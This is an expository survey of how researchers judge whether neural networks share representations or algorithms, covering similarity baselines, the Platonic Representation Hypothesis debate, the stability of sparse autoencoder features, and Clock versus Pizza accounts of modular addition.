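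Other studies found that the agreement weakens in fine detail and with little data. *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025) compared two U-Nets trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces. Their outputs diverged when the images contained only a little noise, a condition that tests how the networks handle finer structure.

In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained slightly different U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and gave them the same noise. The standard network, which shrinks the image three times, produced new and fairly realistic faces. One that shrinks it four times mostly copied training images, and one that shrinks it twice produced badly distorted faces. The original finding is therefore solid for the overall appearance of images from models with plenty of training data, but architecture can matter a lot when data are scarce.

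### Similar outputs with different representations

Two networks can produce the same outputs but have different hidden representations. For example, a network with two linear layers turns an input x into W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same but changes the hidden representation from W₁x to QW₁x.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved that such networks can compute the same function with almost any hidden representation. They illustrate this with a network whose hidden layer arranges the items it has learned in the shape of an elephant. Networks that must also tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom, and their representations have to reflect the task. So if separately trained networks share a representation, the function they share is not enough to explain it.

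A measure that ignores linear transformations would treat W₁x and QW₁x as the same. Nielsen and colleagues showed that representations can differ even by that lenient standard. They built pairs of networks that group inputs by label but arrange the groups differently. They compared the outputs using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities are identical. As they made both networks more confident, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average correlation between the representations after the best linear matching never exceeded 0.001. When both networks are almost certain of the same label, the other labels have probabilities near zero, so rearranging the groups hardly changes the outputs.

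The team also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 that had to represent each image with only two numbers. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one network, but between automobiles and horses in another. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, yet the divergence between their outputs was about 1.1. This trained pair shows that networks with similar losses can have different representations, but only the constructed pairs show that this can also happen when the outputs are nearly identical.

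Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether training history leaves a lasting trace. Each of 20 pairs of networks started from identical weights. One network learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same sequence of examples of all ten digits. In 16 pairs, both networks reached at least 97 percent accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Their average CKA across two layers was about 0.86, and they gave different answers to 3.1 percent of the images.

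After 10,000 steps of shared training, the two groups of networks had average accuracies of 98.60 and 98.48 percent. On a common set of images, networks with those accuracies would disagree on at most 2.9 percent of images on average. The measured disagreement was 2.7 percent, which suggests that the networks in a pair made mostly different mistakes. In a separate run of five pairs, the difference in representations remained after 50,000 steps.

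The representations nevertheless contained much the same information about the digits. When Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on them with 500 examples of each digit, the two groups differed in accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points on average. It is also hard to say whether a CKA of 0.86 is low without knowing how much networks with the same training history differ across seeds.

Representations can also agree when outputs do not, as Klabunde and colleagues found for robust networks whose final layers differed. Almudévar and Ortega prove that representations containing the same information about the input are equally useful for every task based on that input. Their result concerns the best answers that anyone could extract from the representations, so the networks' own final layers may still give different answers.

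### Why agreement in pairs may not define a group

Suppose a researcher counts two networks as the same if their accuracies differ by at most one percentage point. A network with 90 percent accuracy then matches one with 91 percent, which matches one with 92 percent, but the first and last do not match. Similarity within a tolerance is therefore not transitive, so unlike identity, it doesn't always sort networks into separate classes.

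A proper distance at least limits this drift because it obeys the triangle inequality, so two steps of at most ε add up to at most 2ε. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, point out that several common measures of representational similarity, including CKA, violate this inequality. They sampled 100,000 pairs of networks from NAS-Bench-101 and found violations involving 10,128 of them under a measure based on canonical correlation.

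Converting CKA to an angle solves the formal problem, but a chain of high scores still guarantees little about the similarity of the networks at its ends. A CKA of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If networks A and B score 0.9, and so do B and C, the angle between A and C could be twice as large, which gives a CKA of 0.62. With three such links the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.22, and with four there is no guarantee above zero.

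To claim that a group of networks shares one behavior, a researcher should compare each network with a common reference or show that every pair falls within the tolerance. An average over pairs is not enough, because the networks could form two tight clusters that differ from each other.

### What to decide before looking

Researchers should choose the level of agreement, the measure, the tolerance and the test inputs before they see the results. Choosing the measure includes setting details such as the value of k and which layers to compare. Some studies compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, which can be inflated by chance.

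Papers should justify the tolerance they choose as well as state it. Zhang and colleagues required a similarity above 0.6 on CIFAR-10 but lowered the threshold to 0.4 on ImageNet because its images are more complex. They followed earlier work, but the scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

Test inputs have to be able to reveal the differences that matter. A classifier that relies on grass to recognize cows might look the same as a better one if both are tested only on cows in fields.

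Small changes to a criterion can reverse a conclusion. Mutlu's 16 matched pairs met an accuracy standard that Mutlu had set in advance. If the standard had instead required the networks in a pair to give the same answer to 96 percent of the images, the average pair would have passed, but at 97 percent it would have narrowly failed.

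## Chance baselines and ceilings for similarity scores

A similarity score is hard to interpret without two reference points. The null baseline is the score a measure gives to unrelated networks. The ceiling is the highest score researchers can expect, given how much repeated runs of the same network or measuring tool differ. A CKA of 0.86 would be weak evidence of agreement if unrelated networks scored 0.80, and strong evidence if two seeds of the same network scored 0.87. Both reference points matter in a dispute about whether vision and language models represent the world in the same way.

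### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT, proposes that networks with different objectives, training data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are shadows of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should represent the same things as similar.

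"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Few representations work well for many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to favor simple solutions. The paper supports this with a proof for certain learners in an idealized world, where every observation preserves all the information in the event behind it. Real captions omit some of that information, and the paper acknowledges that models with access to different information cannot fully converge.

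"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more of 19 test tasks had more similar representations. It then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. For each pair of a vision model and a language model, it computed mutual k-NN with k = 10 between every layer of one and every layer of the other, and kept the highest score. Better models of either kind agreed more with models of the other kind. The scores reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and the paper leaves open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

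### Why wide networks look alike

Unrelated networks can get high CKA scores just by being wide. Suppose the activation tables X and Y each have n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per unit, and every entry is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The numerator of CKA is ‖YᵀX‖². Each of the d² entries of YᵀX is a sum of n products of independent numbers. The square of each sum averages n, so the numerator is about nd².

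The denominator is ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖. Each of the d diagonal entries of XᵀX is a sum of n squares, so it is about n and adds about n² to ‖XᵀX‖². The other entries, roughly d² of them, add about n each. The total is dn² + d²n, or nd(n + d), and the same holds for Y. Therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

The chance baseline for mutual k-NN doesn't depend on network width. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbors in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among its k nearest neighbors in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The expected score is therefore k/(n − 1).

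| Width d | CKA of noise, 1,024 inputs | CKA of noise, 100,000 inputs | Mutual k-NN of noise (k = 10), 1,024 inputs | Mutual k-NN of noise (k = 10), 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.039 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies width as a confounder in comparisons of large and small models. Larger models are usually wider, and greater width can raise CKA scores even if the models do not agree any better. In the paper's repetition of the original experiment, the ratio of width to number of samples (d/n) ranged from 0.19 to 8. Pure noise would give CKA scores of about 0.16 at the low end of that range and 0.89 at the high end.

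Real activations are not pure noise, and their baseline is usually lower. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA after someone randomly mismatches the inputs of two networks:

average CKA = √(P_A P_B) / (n − 1)

Here P is each representation's effective dimension, (tr K)²/‖K‖², where K is the centered table of similarities between inputs and tr K is the sum of its diagonal. If a network has 4,096 units but its activations vary equally along only 20 directions, P is 20. Two such networks have a baseline of about 0.02 on 1,024 inputs, compared with 0.80 for noise of the same width. Researchers therefore need to measure the baseline for each pair of networks, because the number of units doesn't determine it. They can also use a debiased version of CKA, which has a baseline of zero.

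Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that calculations with random matrices explain why wide models score higher. They suggest that extra dimensions allow the directions for different features to be closer to perpendicular, so the features interfere less and the similarity between two inputs depends more on which features the inputs share. Across 30 models, they found that feature directions were closer to perpendicular in wider models. If their explanation is right, some of the extra similarity is real. Both explanations can be true, and mismatching the inputs helps to separate their effects because it destroys real agreement but leaves the chance baseline.

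### Why deep networks look alike

Taking the best score over all pairs of layers can also make deeper networks seem more alike only because there are more pairs to search. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, while two with 32 layers each have 1,024. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2.

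Neighboring layers have similar representations, so the effective number of draws is smaller than the number of layer pairs. Taking the highest score across pairs can still noticeably inflate the result. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated networks, the highest CKA was consistently greater for networks with 128 layers than for networks with 2.

### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth with a permutation test:

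1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the highest score, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one. Use the same shuffle for every layer, then find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, for example 200.
4. Put the 200 shuffled scores and the original score in order. For a 5 percent significance level, the threshold τ is the 191st of these 201 scores, counting from the lowest.
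5. Calculate the calibrated score, max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20. Any score at or below the threshold becomes 0, while a perfect score remains 1. Shuffling preserves each network's width, depth and distribution of activations, so the threshold reflects all three. Taking the maximum within each shuffle is important because the advantage of deep networks returns if researchers calibrate each pair of layers separately and then choose the best.

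The test assumes that the inputs are interchangeable when the networks are unrelated. If a test set contains ten photographs of each of 100 scenes, for instance, researchers have to restrict the shuffles to those that preserve this grouping.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 images and captions. Calibration reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual k-NN it stayed near 0.85. The team concluded that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears, but agreement about local neighborhoods remains. A version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances showed no agreement after calibration, so the models seemed to agree on which inputs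 are neighbors but not on how close they are. The team named this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

A positive calibrated score shows only that some relationship exists between two models. Models that could only tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones would probably get a positive score.

### Larger test sets and coarse agreement

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues (2026) tested how detailed the local agreement is by keeping the same 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries but searching for their neighbors in much larger collections. Between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, mutual k-NN fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Agreement stayed stable when they set k to 1 percent of the collection instead of fixing it.

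The chance baseline cannot explain this fall. The score of 0.135 on 1,024 items is about 14 times what chance would produce, while 0.008 on 15 million items is about 12,000 times, because chance agreement is much rarer in the larger collection. The two models clearly have something in common at that scale, yet on average they share less than 1 percent of an item's ten nearest neighbors. Identical representations would share all ten, however large the collection.

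Koepke and colleagues argue that small test sets can show only coarse agreement. A collection of 1,024 Wikipedia images might contain only a handful of cars, so those cars are the nearest neighbors of another car in both models. With millions of images, the nearest neighbor can be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model and a caption about the same make in the language model. Both neighbors are reasonable, but they no longer match. Gröger and colleagues also used a small test set, in which ten neighbors made up about 1 percent of the inputs. Koepke and colleagues therefore think the local agreement that survived calibration reflects the same broad categories as the global similarity that did not.

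The original trend in agreement with vision models partly continued in newer language models when they were ranked by next-word prediction or commonsense questions. When they were ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement leveled off, and the original trend line predicted it less accurately than a simple average would have.

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that this collapse comes at least partly from the finer distinctions that larger test sets demand at a fixed k. They measured mutual k-NN on sets of 256 to 16,384 images and estimated how quickly each kind of pair lost agreement:

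| Networks compared | Typical change in mutual k-NN (k = 10) when the test set doubles |
|---|---|
| Unrelated networks | Falls by 50 percent |
| A vision model and a language model | Falls by about 33 percent |
| Two vision models | Falls by about 14 percent |
| Two language models that differ only in seed | Falls by less than 1 percent |

These results partly support both sides. A falling score does not show that a small test set gave a wrong answer. But two seeds of one model agreed almost equally well at every test set size, so a finer test does not have to lower the score. The rapid decline between vision and language models is therefore good evidence that they organize fine detail differently.

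### Does the global trend really disappear?

In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* questioned the contrast between local and global agreement, because mutual k-NN ignores distances and CKA does not. A fair comparison would change the scale without changing the kind of information measured. The paper therefore built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. After calibration, all 204 pairs of vision and language models still agreed more than expected by chance, and larger models generally agreed more.

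You et al. then gave less credit to shared links and neighbors when the two models disagreed about the distances. Under a fairly strict version of this rule, less than 6 percent of the original agreement remained for either the trees or the nearest neighbors. Some loss was inevitable because the rule can only lower a score. More importantly, the advantage of larger models also faded. The team concluded that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

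The overlap between the minimum spanning trees of vision and language models mostly repeats the nearest-neighbor result, so it is weaker evidence for global convergence than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link between each input and its nearest neighbor, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 percent of the links the models shared. The remaining links still matched more often than chance in nearly every pair of models, but they showed no established trend with model size.

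Shi and colleagues also found a problem with calibrating the score of the best pair of layers. CKA has a different baseline for each pair, and the threshold tends to follow the highest of these baselines, even if another pair produced the best real score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.40, while a larger one has a best score of 0.66 and a threshold of 0.55. Their calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.24, so the small model now ranks higher. This problem barely affects mutual k-NN, whose baseline is the same for every pair of layers.

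The effect on real models was large. The rank correlation between model size and CKA changed as follows in four families of language models:

| Family | Best pair of layers, raw | Best pair of layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared middle layers or last layers instead of searching for the best pair of layers, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the model families. Calibration also had little effect on debiased CKA. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few to establish a trend in either family.

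A seemingly minor preprocessing choice can reverse the trend with model size. The original study limited extreme activations before comparing models. With that step, larger BLOOMZ models agreed more with vision models at their middle layers (rank correlation 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mutual k-NN). Without it, they agreed less (−1.00 and −0.92). Agreement above chance on broad neighborhoods is well supported, but the claim that it grows with model size is less secure, even for local measures.

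Bangachev and colleagues offer one explanation of why models might share neighborhoods but not distances. They treat each input as having a few attributes, such as "dog" or "outdoors," and suppose that models detect the same attributes but weight them differently. Inputs that share many attributes would then be neighbors in every model, but the exact distances would depend on how much weight each model gives each attribute.

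### Ceilings for vision and language models

A score of 0.16 could be low because two models differ, or because no pair of models could score much higher under the same conditions. One way to estimate the ceiling is to compare models that receive the same kind of input. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports mutual k-NN scores between 0.35 and 0.62 for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models on the collections of 1 million and 15 million items. The score of 0.008 between vision and language models is about 2 percent of the lowest of these.

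The models come much closer to the ceiling on other measures. On ImageNet photographs with detailed captions, the CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92 percent of the score between vision models. A stricter measure, which correlates two models' rankings of the distances between all pairs of inputs, gave 51 to 58 percent. Scores stopped rising once captions reached about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not seem to explain the whole gap.

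By the same stricter measure, vision and language models reached 77 to 85 percent of the ceiling within single ImageNet categories, a higher share than for all the photographs together. This is some evidence against the claim that the models share only coarse structure.

The caption itself is another source of error. One person might describe a photograph as "a man walking a dog," and another as "a rainy street in autumn." Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions of each scene to separate what a model represents about the scene from what it represents about one person's wording. Under Kutlu's assumptions,

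measured CKA = corrected CKA × R_image × R_text

where each R is a reliability between 0 and 1 that depends on how consistently a model represents different descriptions or views of the same scene. If two language models both have a corrected CKA of 0.60 with a vision model, but their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, they will score 0.48 and 0.24 when the image side is perfectly reliable.

Kutlu compared 16 language models with DINOv2 and found differences of this size. On a set of photographs, 11 of the models had raw scores between 0.27 and 0.52, but corrected scores between 0.64 and 0.67. The correction also changed the ranking on a set of video clips. A sentence encoder with 22 million weights had a higher raw score than three language models with about 7 billion each, but after correction it scored lower than two of them. Its raw score was higher because it represented different captions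 of the same clip more consistently.

Where Kutlu could check the correction, it worked well for video clips. Estimates from just two captions predicted the scores from averages of 6, 12 and 18 captions with a mean error of at most 0.004. A similar test on photographs was less precise and missed the accuracy target Kutlu had set in advance. The corrected score describes agreement with the average caption people would write, and averaging more captions will not recover details that everyone leaves out.

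### When the measuring tool has its own seed

Researchers who want to know which features two networks share often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that they train on the activations of a larger one. It approximates each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a learned list, called a dictionary:

h ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Most of the numbers z are zero for any input. Ideally, each direction a corresponds to a recognizable feature, such as text about tennis. Bangachev and colleagues found that these sparse features often agreed better across models than the original activations, which makes them attractive for testing universality.

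The autoencoder has its own random seed, so retraining it on the same activations can produce a different dictionary. If researchers train one autoencoder on each of two networks and find that few features match, the networks may differ, or the autoencoders may be unstable across seeds.

The instability seems to depend strongly on dictionary size. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on one layer of a reasoning model, each with only 15 features. They paired the features of every two dictionaries one to one and counted a match when the cosine between the directions exceeded 0.7. On average, 93.3 percent of features matched. They contrast this with the roughly 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose reported for large dictionaries. Size may not explain the whole difference, because Venhoff and colleagues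 also averaged the activations over whole sentences.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic about large dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that a small dictionary captures the most common features in the data, and that a larger one should capture the same features and rarer ones. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two models that turn text into vectors. In dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features, about 70 percent had a match in every larger dictionary. When they changed the training data instead, 26 to 59 percent of features matched.

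These figures are not directly comparable with the 30 percent, because Peng and colleagues changed the dictionary's size or its data and used different models. They are still evidence against the view that the features are arbitrary. A common feature may be stable even if many rare ones in the same dictionary are not, and a single match rate can hide that difference.

Match rates also need a null baseline. In 64 dimensions, the closest of 1,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.4 with any given direction, but in 4,096 dimensions the figure is only about 0.05. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks trained to solve physics equations, therefore compares the agreement between autoencoders trained from different seeds with the agreement between random dictionaries of the same size. The exact matching rule may matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) matched each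 feature with the most similar one in the other dictionary, allowing several features to share a match, and obtained nearly the same matches as with one-to-one pairing.

Researchers can train several autoencoders on each network to separate the autoencoders' instability from differences between networks. Suppose 25 percent of features match between networks A and B. If only 30 percent match between autoencoders trained on the same network, whether A or B, most of the mismatch could come from the autoencoders. If 93 percent match within each network, the networks' representations probably do differ. That difference could still come from the networks' seeds, so a claim about architecture also requires comparing separately trained networks of the same architecture.

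Both rates must use the same measure. Venhoff and colleagues could compare the directions of features because all their autoencoders described the same layer of one network. The units of two different networks do not correspond, so researchers have to compare features by their activity on a shared set of inputs. They should then estimate the ceiling from activity too, because two features can point in similar directions and still respond to different inputs.

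## When two networks run the same algorithm: the modular addition dispute

To find out whether two networks run the same algorithm, researchers have to look beyond outputs and representations and work out what each network does step by step. This is rarely possible for a large model, so much of the debate concerns a small task, addition modulo n. A network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by n. For example, with n = 12, as on a clock face, 9 + 5 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2.

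Small networks can learn modular addition perfectly, and researchers can check every answer because there are only n² possible input pairs for a modulus n. Even so, researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether different networks solve it in the same way.

### Adding angles and averaging positions

Suppose the numbers 0 to 11 lie around a circle, 30 degrees apart, so that 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. To add 9 and 5, the Clock algorithm adds their angles. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

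The Pizza algorithm averages the two positions instead. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies inside the circle, in the direction of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2. The numbers 1 and 1 also add up to 2, and their midpoint is at 30 degrees, directly across the center from 210. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, and doubling the angle gives the same answer for both directions along that line.

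A network places each number t on a circle at (cos wt, sin wt), where w = 2πk/n and the whole number k is called the frequency. Consecutive numbers are neighbors on the circle when k = 1, and when k = 5 each number is five places further around than the one before.

In the Clock algorithm, the network multiplies coordinates to add the angles:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

It does the same for the sine, then gives each possible answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. In the Pizza algorithm, the average of the two positions is

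cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The network then doubles the angle with the help of absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is a weakness because it makes every answer score zero when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On the 12-hour circle, for example, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. Networks avoid this problem by using several frequencies, because a pair that is opposite at one frequency is usually not opposite at another. The Clock algorithm also benefits from several frequencies, because with n = 113 and a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer scores 0.9985.

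### From one algorithm to several

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found the Clock algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained on 30 percent of the pairs for n = 113. The network used five frequencies, and a sum of five cosines, one per frequency, explained 95 percent of the variance in its scores. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is strong evidence because it tests what the network's performance depends on as well as what its activations look like. The team reports broadly consistent results for other depths, moduli and amounts of training data.

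Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use a generalization of this algorithm for every finite group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In their scheme, the network turns each operation a into a matrix ρ(a), multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b), and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. These matrices form what mathematicians call a representation of the group, a term unrelated to a network's activations. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the Clock score.

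In a network trained on the 120 rearrangements, two of these representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the scores. Networks with other seeds and architectures learned different representations, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished strong universality, in which all similarly trained networks learn the same circuits, from weak universality, in which they share only the underlying principles. They considered their results compelling evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

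In 2024 Dashiell Stander and three colleagues gave a different account of networks trained on permutations. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), Stander's team used the same training conditions as the other team but found circuits based on cosets. A coset is one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In addition modulo 6, for instance, {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5} are cosets, each containing the numbers with the same remainder after division by 3. Since both teams trained their networks the same way, the disagreement may be about how to describe the networks.

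Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the Pizza algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and varied the strength of attention, the mechanism that controls how much each input influences the others. Standard attention can multiply the two inputs, as the Clock algorithm requires. When the team replaced it with constant attention, the network could only add the inputs before passing them to ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so two such units can compute an absolute value.

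They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart:

- Gradient symmetricity is the cosine similarity between the effects on a score of small changes to a's and b's coordinates. It should be near 1 for Pizza, which treats the two inputs alike. It was 0.99 in a typical network with constant attention and 0.33 in one with standard attention.
- Distance irrelevance compares how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference a − b and among all pairs. It should be low for Pizza, whose scores depend on that difference. The same two networks had values of 0.17 and 0.85.

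As Zhong and colleagues increased the attention strength, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

Zhong and colleagues restricted the analysis to accurate networks whose coordinates formed clean circles, which were 34 percent of the accurate one-layer networks and no more than 12 percent of the deeper ones. The sharp boundary between Clock and Pizza might not hold for the other accurate networks.

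### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks carry out a single, more abstract algorithm. It is named after the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that if n is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, then a number's remainder modulo n is determined by its remainders modulo those factors. To add 8 and 6 modulo 15, for example, one can add them modulo 3, which gives 2, and modulo 5, which gives 4. The first result limits the answer to {2, 5, 8, 11, 14} and the second to {4, 9, 14}, so the answer is 14, the only number in both sets.

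This method does not work for a prime such as 59, which has no factors other than 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduce approximate cosets. The response of a unit with frequency 15 to a number t varies roughly as cos(2π · 15t/59). Adding 4 to t advances the angle by 60/59 of a turn, so the response barely changes. The numbers 51, 55, 0, 4 and 8 therefore have similar angles and form an approximate coset. No single unit identifies the answer, but units with different frequencies respond most strongly to different approximate cosets, and the correct answer is where these overlap.

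The team tested this account on plain multilayer networks and on transformers with constant or standard attention, using one to four layers. They varied the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and trained each combination with ten random seeds. In many of these settings, accuracy stayed at 100% when they replaced the units' responses with fitted sine waves. The sum of one wave in a and one wave in b described each first-layer unit well. Describing later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b.

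The team proposed approximate cosets after an earlier prediction failed. They had expected networks to use exact cosets when n is composite. But across 100,000 seeds for n = 91 (7 × 13), frequencies that correspond to exact cosets were no more common than others. For n = 66, the networks did prefer exact cosets. The broader concept fits both results, so neither one tests it.

### How many frequencies a network needs

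The account makes a more testable prediction about the number of frequencies. Suppose a network uses m frequencies chosen at random and adds up their Clock scores, so that the right answer scores m. McCracken and colleagues' Theorem 4.7 states that, with probability at least ρ, every wrong answer scores lower by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

With ρ = 1/2 and δ = π/e³, or about 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n. Since ln 59 is 4.08 and ln 1,009 is 6.92, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and seven for n = 1,009. The modulus is 17 times larger, but the network needs only two more frequencies. Other choices of ρ and δ change the numbers considerably:

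| Modulus n | δ = 0.156, ρ = 0.5 | δ = 0.156, ρ = 0.95 | δ = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 | All available frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 29 |
| 1,009 | 7 | 10 | 17 | 504 |

McCracken and colleagues use approximations in the derivation and call the result a heuristic in their appendix. They also say it is unclear which values of ρ and δ best describe real networks. The useful prediction is therefore that the number of frequencies grows in proportion to log n.

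Experiments support this for networks that learn their own coordinates for the input numbers. Logarithmic curves fitted the number of frequencies very well in transformers with n up to 4,013 and multilayer networks with n up to 4,999. However, the team also changed the learning rate and weight decay as n increased, and widened the multilayer networks in proportion to n. They found that such settings can change the number of frequencies, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of n.

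### Do Clock networks exist?

Several of the same researchers later made the stronger claim that Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). They trained 703 networks of each of four architectures on addition modulo 59, then grouped first-layer units by frequency and examined each group's inputs before the ReLU. With either constant or standard attention, these inputs formed a filled disc, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. The same was true of the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, including the one meant to illustrate Clock.

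A multilayer network that receives a and b as separate inputs, rather than their sum, produced a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. The team reconciles this with the other results by noting that the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But if each unit's response is the sum of one wave in a and one in b, the group must mathematically form a torus or a projection of one. The important empirical finding is therefore that first-layer units have this simple form.

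The disc is good evidence that Clock and Pizza networks begin in much the same way. It doesn't show whether they produce the same scores, and Zhong and colleagues had defined Pizza by its pattern of scores, regardless of the circuit that produces it. On their gradient measure, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still found a difference between the two kinds of attention, which they label "very strong" in their table. The difference in distance irrelevance was smaller. They also used different learning rates and weight decays for the two kinds, so attention may not explain all of the remaining difference. Their results are better evidence that the networks share a first layer than that they share the whole algorithm.

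*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the ReLU layer's output for every input to show that the layer doubles the angle, but did not explain how it does so. Two networks could both run the Pizza algorithm and still differ at this more detailed level.

### When a more abstract description is informative

Describing networks more abstractly can reveal a real similarity, as the search for common structure does in the philosopher Michael Weisberg's account of robustness. It can also make a disagreement disappear by leaving out whatever differs between the networks. The description is informative if it predicts measurements that nobody has made yet and rules out some possible solutions, rather than fitting every accurate network.

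McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer units of the simple form activate on approximate cosets. They acknowledge that every sinusoidal unit satisfies this theorem, so observing approximate cosets adds nothing once one knows that the units follow sine waves. The claim that they follow sine waves does have content, because an accurate network can work without them. For example, three ReLU units are enough to add modulo n:

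h₁ = a + b, h₂ = ReLU(a + b − n + 1), h₃ = ReLU(a + b − n)

The difference h₂ − h₃ is 1 if a + b is at least n, and 0 otherwise, so the remainder is s = h₁ − n(h₂ − h₃). Scoring each answer c by 2cs − c² gives the highest score to c = s. For 9 + 5 modulo 12, the three units output 14, 3 and 2, so s = 14 − 12(3 − 2) = 2.

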